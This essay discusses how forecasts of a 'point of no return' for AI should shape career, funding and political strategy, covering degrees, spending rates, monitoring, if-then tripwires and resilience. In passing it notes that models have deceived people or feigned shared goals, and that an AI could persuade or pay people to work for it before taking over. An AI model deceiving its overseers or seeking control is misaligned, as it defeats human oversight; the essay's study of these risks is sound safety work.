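*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) argues its case using Metaculus forecasts from the time, which gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive more than six years later and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. Excluding the 9%, delaying a career by six years would preserve 41/91, or 45%, of its value, even if all work after AGI were worthless. A degree that made someone 2.2 times as effective would make up for the delay.

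Lawsen didn't think anyone should take the Metaculus figures at face value. He also pointed out that students often do useful research during a PhD, that some jobs require one, and that people differ greatly in how well a PhD suits them. A student can drop out if AI advances faster than expected, but getting into a programme at short notice is harder.

A commenter replied that early work is worth more because fewer people are doing it. If the AI safety field grows by 10 to 20% a year, each person's share of the work shrinks by a factor of 2.6 to 6.2 over ten years. Lawsen answered that a degree replaces the least experienced years of a career, and that people working just before AGI will have a much better idea of what it looks like.

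Lawsen's calculation needs updating for 2026. A six-year degree begun in September 2027 would end in 2033. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably take over AI research in 2027, the degree makes sense mainly if AI progress slows. Erdil expects full automation much later, so on his forecast the student would probably graduate before it happens, though perhaps not before the point of no return.

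Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, doubts the traditional academic path for a different reason. He told a conference at Stanford in June that AGI might arrive within three years, and that a single prompt to a new model might soon surpass two years of a researcher's work, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026). Such a model would make that research obsolete even if people never lost control of AI.

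Some ways into the field are quicker. For people who already have some work experience, 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* typically recommends spending 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people who work on it, then applying for jobs. At 40 hours a week, the reading and meetings take five weeks at most.

Ord thinks people who work on AI risk now undervalue slow projects. He once believed there was no time to write another book, but he gives only about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will come within the five years a book takes, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, accounting for AI timelines will leave it the best option about half the time.

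An earlier deadline weakens this argument but does not refute it. If the point of no return came two years before transformative AI, Ord's book would be in time only if transformative AI were at least seven years away. His median is 2038, about twelve years away, so the book would keep between 50 and 80% of its value. The two-year difference matters much more to someone who expects transformative AI in 2028.

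### Foundational research and research for immediate use

A test for deception that AI companies can run next year has a short lead time. A theory of how goals form in AI systems might take many years, and companies would then need more time to build methods on it. The theory would be more valuable than the test if it arrived in time, but it is also more likely to arrive after the point of no return.

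Some researchers need to start slow projects now, even if most choose quicker ones. If the point of no return turns out to be seven years away, they can start a one-year project at any time in the next six years, but they have to start a six-year project within the next year. Some people conclude that researchers should do the quick work now and leave the slow work for later, but when each step depends on the one before, adding people later can't fully make up for the lost time. Lawsen's critic argued that 100 people working for one year won't achieve nearly as much as 10 people working for ten.

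Research done quickly may still go unused. One guide to planning for AGI within three years recommends multiplying the importance of a research direction by the chance that an AI company will adopt the results. An outsider whose work has a 5% chance of adoption may do better to spend the time getting hired by the company.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, applies the rule to an even shorter period. He thinks that if the leading company can't solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving itself, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or severe slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He recommends that outside researchers measure AI progress, the automation of AI research and how companies divide their computing power, because a pause would depend on these measurements. He also wants them to investigate incidents inside the companies, and some people to keep working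 on alignment in case there is no pause.

### Spending money now or saving it

A donor can invest money while waiting for better opportunities, but can't use it to reduce the risk after the point of no return. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled a single funder who buys research and influence over AI development and invests the rest. The best spending rate was usually between 5 and 35% of the funder's capital a year, whereas they estimated that the community was spending at most 3%. The rate was highest when making AI safe was hard and the median date for AGI was 2030. When safety was equally hard but the median was 2050, the rate fell to about 5 or 6%.

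Ignoring interest, a funder who spends 3% of the remaining money each year still has 89% of the original sum after four years, while one who spends 35% has 18%. If the point of no return comes then, whatever money is left is too late to help.

The main reason to keep some money is that a clear warning may come shortly before AGI. In the model, a six-month warning, during which the funder spends 10% of its money, improves the outcome by 36% compared with no warning. Unexpectedly, it also raises the best rate of spending beforehand. But money saved for the warning period is useful only if the warning comes before the funder's point of no return. In Kokotajlo's story about persuasion, officials could already have stopped listening by the time AGI is obviously close.

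These results depend on guesses about how much spending improves safety. Another model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also favours faster spending if AGI is near, but its best rate never exceeds 5% a year, and its creator says the model is wrong. The case for spending faster if AGI is near is therefore more reliable than any specific rate.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much a funder loses by planning around the wrong date. A funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines, then switched to short ones and spent accordingly, would do 40% better. One who switched from short to medium timelines would do only 20% better. Someone who plans around transformative AI when the point of no return comes years earlier is making the more harmful mistake, which is to assume too much time.

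### Building political support

In Kokotajlo's story about profitable AI, people wish they had built a political movement before the opposition grew strong. Yet when a reader asked him how to start one, he was wary because he thought politicising AI risk would make careful solutions harder. He preferred lobbying and think-tank work as long as there was no massive organised opposition. The reader replied that companies would always have more money for lobbying than their critics, so only a popular movement could stand up to them.

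Kokotajlo's caution is reasonable if people can build a movement quickly once they need it. But how late they can start depends on how long their opponents take to organise, as well as how long the movement takes to become effective. If, for example, a movement needs four years and the industry needs two to organise against regulation, campaigners who wait for the industry to begin will become effective two years after the industry is fully organised.

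The public has since become more receptive. Alexander (2026) writes in *Against SURA* that until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a global pause had little chance, so they prepared to help a careful company use its lead well. After ChatGPT alarmed the public, they put more effort into a pause. Alexander thinks they were right to do so, but that some have now gone too far by asking careful companies to stop on their own, with no plan for what happens if their competitors keep racing. Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that involving the public isn't very dangerous and that too little regulation would do far more harm than too much.

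A shorter deadline leaves fewer political options. For people without technical skills, Jurkovic recommends persuading AI companies to slow down without government involvement, or lobbying California for a law or executive order. He would turn to Congress and the White House only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face hack. This approach makes sense if people have at most a year, because most measures in one of the leading federal bills would take 18 months to start.

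If people have longer, such a narrow plan could waste an opportunity or damage their credibility. In *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025) expected powerful AI soon but worried about backing policies that made sense only if he was right. Until then he had advocated measures that would be useful whether powerful AI came early or late. Mowshowitz proposes a stricter test. A good plan can't assume there will be time after 2027, and it must have a fallback if the crucial events come later. Few single projects would pass, but a group can meet both conditions more easily by having some members work on quick projects and others on slow ones.

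### What to monitor

Someone forecasting transformative AI can watch benchmarks, computing power and economic growth. To forecast the point of no return, they also need to watch what people can still do about AI.

Political openness affects how long it takes to pass a law. Forecasters could track whether officials meet critics of the AI companies, whether bills reach a vote and how governments respond to accidents. If the point of no return is at the start of 2030 and a law normally takes four years, campaigners had to begin by the start of 2026, but they have until the start of 2028 if an alarmed legislature could pass it in two. A forecaster who looked only at benchmarks would miss those two extra years.

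Secrecy at AI companies matters because people can't respond to dangers they don't know about. Signs of it include how much companies redact from outside assessments, whether evaluators can test unreleased models, and how long companies use a model internally before releasing it. If that delay grows from three months to a year, tests of public models will reveal a dangerous ability nine months later than before.

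Switching AI off becomes more disruptive as institutions depend on it more. A hospital or ministry could measure this by working without AI for a day and recording what stopped. If the disruption grows every year, Alfour's soft point of no return is getting closer, even if the AI hasn't improved.

AI also depends on people, which gives them leverage over it. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra describes self-sufficient AI, which would control enough factories, mines and robots to maintain itself and grow without human labour. People would lose an important source of leverage at that point, but they could lose their last chance to keep control much earlier, because an AI that still needed workers might be able to persuade or pay people to work for it.

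### Who has changed plans

The clearest case is 80,000 Hours, which announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on helping AGI go well and do less to build the wider effective altruism community. It also asked others, whatever their cause, to consider whether their work should pay off sooner. Its stated reasons were the significant risks and the limited work done on them. It still doesn't think everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

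The AI Futures Project, best known for its forecasts, has spent recent months working on how to slow AI down. It calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time for a deal with China (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A slowdown would postpone the deadline, so it would also help people with slow projects. In the worked example, delaying the point of no return by three years would raise the chance of finishing the degree in time from 30% to 60%.

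TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) reports that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has stopped saving because he believes AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. For that decision, the date of the catastrophe matters more than the point of no return, because people could still spend their savings between the two. In AI 2027, they could do so for more than two years after losing their last chance to keep control.

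Changes on this scale may be uncommon. In November 2026, Jurkovic judged that most people doing nontechnical work on AI safety still had plans that were unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months.

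## Objections to building strategy on a forecast point of no return

People who have kept their long-term plans may have done so knowing about the deadline. Some accept that a forecaster can define a point of no return for a particular group and the actions open to it, but think that planning around the forecast would do more harm than good.

### A forecast that moves the date

In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, and her interviewer argue that predictions about AI can affect the outcome. Predictions about the next pope, by contrast, don't affect which cardinal wins. Huang compares AI predictions to hype in venture capital, where investors fund a technology because they expect it to win, and it wins because of the money.

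If people believe in a deadline, their reactions could move it either way. Alarmed governments might act and postpone it, but governments and companies that think the winner will take everything might race and bring it closer. eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End* (2026) attributes the worry about racing to some critics of dramatic timelines.

Suppose the point of no return will come at the start of 2030 if nobody responds. Suppose also that a public forecast causes more alarm the nearer its date, and that each year by which it falls short of 2036 delays the real date by six months. If F is the forecast date and T is the real one,

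T = 2030 + (2036 − F) / 2

A forecast of the point of no return can change when it happens. Suppose a forecast of 2030 provokes enough action to delay it to 2033. If the forecasters then announce 2033, people relax and it comes in mid-2031 instead. In this example, only a forecast of 2032 would come true. But that date doesn't help a government decide what to do, because it already assumes how the government will react.

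The best reply is to make forecasts conditional, for example by giving one date if nobody slows AI down and another if the United States and China agree on limits. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made the first kind of forecast, predicting what happens if AI progresses as fast as it can. The objection applies mainly to governments and leading companies, whose choices can change the date. A student choosing a degree has no such influence, so she needs an ordinary forecast that allows for what governments will probably do.

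Kokotajlo told Huang that he and his co-authors didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to influence events much. She thought he probably underrated his influence, and she seems to have been right, since Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read AI 2027. Huang would have preferred the group to publish its policy recommendations alongside it, but Kokotajlo thought they would make more sense to people who had first seen where AI was heading.

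### Revised dates and lost credibility

In December 2025, the AI 2027 team published a model with later dates, and the press treated it as a retreat. The Irish Examiner wrote that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and eWeek described him and his collaborators as "backpedaling".

Much of the apparent retreat came from comparing different kinds of numbers, as Lifland explained in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. 2027 was the team's mode, the single most likely year, while the new dates came from running the model with median settings. The mode of an AI timeline is usually well before its median, so switching from one to the other can look like a delay even if the forecaster hasn't changed her mind.

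Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast, but by less than the headlines implied. His median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but a reader who compared the 2027 in the scenario's title with eWeek's date of 2034 for superintelligence would have inferred a seven-year delay. Lifland accepted some of the blame, because the team hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode.

Climate scientists have had the same trouble with deadlines. In 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. News reports turned the early end of that range into a 12-year deadline for avoiding catastrophe. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, warn that people will stop believing climate scientists if the deadline passes without the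 disaster they expected. In 2017, seven prominent figures had written in *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions didn't start to fall by 2020. That deadline had already passed when Legal Planet published *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020).

Forecasters can reply that refusing to revise a date would be worse. The AI Futures Project's dates moved earlier again during 2026, so anyone who relaxed because of the headlines in January had reason to worry again by November. The headlines show only that reporters misunderstood the forecast, and nobody has measured whether officials took the group less seriously afterwards.

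Another objection is that a forecaster can lose credibility even if she predicts the point of no return correctly. Suppose she says 2030, and people do lose their last chance to keep control of AI that year. In 2031 they may be healthier and richer than ever, as they are after the vote in AI 2027. They would see much the same thing if she had been wrong, so they may conclude that her forecast was a false alarm.

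Even people who know the subject well can confuse the date of the point of no return with the date AGI arrives. In November 2020, a month after arguing that the two dates could be years apart, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. Lifland's history of the group's forecasts lists this as Kokotajlo's median for AGI.

### Panic, fatalism and slow work

A deadline may also make people work badly. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, met people who had put parts of their lives on hold because they considered AI an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), she argues that how much people should sacrifice depends on how long the emergency will last and how well they know what to do about it.

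Skipping sleep may help in an emergency that lasts five hours, but it does harm over a year. Suppose a researcher raises her working week from 40 hours to 60, burns out after 26 weeks and does no work for the next 26. She works 1,560 hours that year instead of 2,080. But if the deadline is six months away, she works 1,560 hours before it instead of 1,040. The longer week gives her more hours before the deadline only if the deadline is less than nine months away.

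Salamon puts more weight on how well people know what to do. Someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage may reasonably take a dull job with long hours, because she knows the money will solve the problem. Salamon thought nobody knew as clearly how to make AI safe. People who gave up their hobbies, friendships and wide reading to work on one idea might be losing abilities they would need later. She wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period was two years away or more than thirty, but her advice didn't depend much on which.

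Her argument is strong for open-ended research but weaker for well-understood tasks. Engineers have a fairly good idea of the equipment that inspectors would need to check how a data centre uses its chips. If a treaty might depend on having that equipment in two years, some engineers have good reason to work long hours on it now.

Other people may give up. A friend of Huang's who works in AI safety told her that AI 2027 was really depressing. Asayama and colleagues worry more that officials who are short of time may ignore concerns that seem less urgent, such as fairness, or look for ways to extend the deadline. For example, a government could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight instead of cutting emissions, but it would have to remove huge amounts of carbon from the air later. Politicians may also be tempted to bypass ordinary government in an emergency. The Bennett School of Public Policy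 (2021) cites the scientist James Lovelock, who called for suspending democracy to fight a war on emissions.

These warnings rest mostly on general psychology and individual examples, and Asayama and colleagues don't measure how voters or officials responded to the 2030 deadline. They acknowledge that the deadline may have made people feel more urgency, as the rise of a youth climate movement suggests. A deadline can also be a reason to protect slow work, since the slowest projects have to start first.

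### One date for many groups

Different groups lose their influence at different times, so a single forecast date will be wrong for most of them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list five levels at which people can control AI: governments, model developers, application developers, the organisations that deploy AI, and end users. They also expect powerful AI to affect different parts of the economy at different times. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can never withdraw the model. But a hospital can still decide not to use the model, and a regulator can still forbid hospitals to use it.

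Suppose outside researchers lose their influence at the start of 2028, safety staff in AI companies at the start of 2029, legislators at the start of 2031 and heads of government at the start of 2032. If everyone planned around the average date, the start of 2030, the researchers would finish two years too late and the safety staff one year too late. Legislators would give up one year too early, and heads of government two years too early.

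Forecasters can avoid this by giving each group its own date, but groups that depend on one another also need a common schedule. If a treaty has to be in force by the start of 2032, and diplomats need two years to negotiate it after engineers develop a way for inspectors to check compliance, then the engineers have to finish by the start of 2030. The treaty's date sets that deadline, even if the engineers would still have other kinds of influence in 2031.

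### Influence after the date

People who treat everything after the point of no return as unimportant could waste a lot of remaining influence, because a group that can no longer reduce the risk *significantly* may still be able to reduce it a little. Suppose a group counts any reduction smaller than 2 percentage points as insignificant and can now lower the chance of human extinction by only 1.9 points. It has passed its point of no return, but with eight billion people alive, its work would still save about 150 million lives in expectation.

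Uncertainty about the date adds to the waste. A group might think there is a 70% chance that it is already too late, and that otherwise it could still reduce the risk by 10 percentage points. Its work would then reduce the risk by 3 points on average, far above its own threshold. The group would lose that expected reduction if it acted as if the date had certainly passed.

Asayama and colleagues say that deadlines create the illusion of a cliff edge, when climate change is more likely to cause damage slowly and intermittently. This objection applies well to gradual disempowerment, since people who have lost some influence can still try to keep the rest, but less well to a sudden AI takeover. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that people should prepare for a world in which they get "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk, and if they fail, there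 may be very little left to save.

Karnofsky thinks people have a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the effort to prevent one hardly grows. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, he therefore prefers a list of useful moves to a single plan that fails if any step fails. A planner can combine this approach with a forecast by treating the point of no return as a time to change tasks, perhaps from preventing a dangerous system to limiting its access. The planner would stop a task only when there is something better to do.

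### Acting on a measured capability

Some proposals try to do without a date. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, suggests that companies and governments decide in advance what they will do when AI reaches a particular capability, which he calls a tripwire. In his example, if a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, its developer would have to train it to refuse dangerous requests and also keep its weights from being stolen or published, because anyone who obtained the weights could undo that training.

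A commitment to take precautions once a model has a certain capability avoids several of the problems with a forecast date. If AI advances slowly, nobody has raised a false alarm, and companies don't pay for precautions they don't yet need. Evaluators can also test whether a model has a capability, but not whether people have lost their last chance to act.

But the response takes time, so whoever sets the tripwire has to estimate how long after the tripwire is crossed the danger will arrive. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs six months to improve its security. The tripwire has to come at least nine months before the danger. If AI starts improving twice as fast, the same progress takes only four and a half months, and the company has to set the tripwire at a lower level of capability. A commitment without a date therefore still depends on a forecast, though one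 that covers months instead of decades.

People also have to keep the commitment. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes commitments someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI seemed to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done these things or come close, and companies haven't paused. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that around 2010, people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape.

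A defender could reply that the models that did this were too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the imagined tripwires were badly chosen. That may be true, but a company could say the same about any tripwire it had crossed. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would have the most powerful countries sign such commitments and check on one another. One critic asked whether the idea was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop".

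An accident could be the trigger instead. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* recommends having policies ready for when an AI does serious harm and the public demands action, whether that comes in six months or six years. Otherwise governments might choose a policy that sounds good but does harm, such as restricting the use of AI while companies train more powerful models at full speed. The playbook doesn't depend on predicting a date, but it works only if the accident happens while people can still respond.

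### Policies that suit many dates

Other policies are worth having whenever the point of no return comes. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay by Lifland, Larsen and colleagues from both projects, lists several that they all wanted: independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and a ban on giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems. They also agreed that it would be dangerous for AI to improve rapidly in secret.

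Since the policies don't depend on a forecast, they can still make sense if a forecast is wrong. The essay's authors all expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in September 2026, but this is no reason to drop whistleblower protection.

A policy that would be useful whatever the date can still be adopted too late. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides supported. People can support these policies without committing to a forecast date, so they don't have to say when the policies must be in force. Governments may also pass only the policies everyone supports and omit a stricter one, such as a limit on training,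 that would matter most if the date were near.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor reject planning around a sudden loss of control. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. In their view, AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so companies, regulators and users have many chances to shape its effects after developers have built a more capable model. They want governments to invest in resilience, which is society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them.

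There is good reason to distrust forecasts of the point of no return in particular, because they require predicting AI's effects on society as well as its technical progress. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* praises the technical predictions in an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, but says that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded.

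Resilience also helps against attackers who ignore the rules. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI used to find weaknesses in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders better. These measures work regardless of who built the attacker's AI. They argue that restricting access to powerful models gives defenders at most a few months before others catch up. But that still sets a deadline, because hospitals have to fix their software before attackers get an equally capable model.

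The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users of AI matter more than the slowest. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, although hospitals are cautious about adopting AI officially. AI companies can use their own models at once, so people could lose control inside a company before any customer or regulator can respond. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI too fast for regulators to intervene in time, so they want to track the speed of adoption. By 2025, they had seen no examples of such fast adoption in high-stakes work. They also agree that their view will have failed if, within a decade, developers build and deploy AI that matches top humans at nearly everything.

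They recommend that governments stay ready to change course in case that happens. Yet they also cautiously favour some policies that they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as encouraging developers to publish their models' weights. A government can drop a subsidy or rewrite a regulation, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so it would have to change course before developers published any model it would later want to withdraw.
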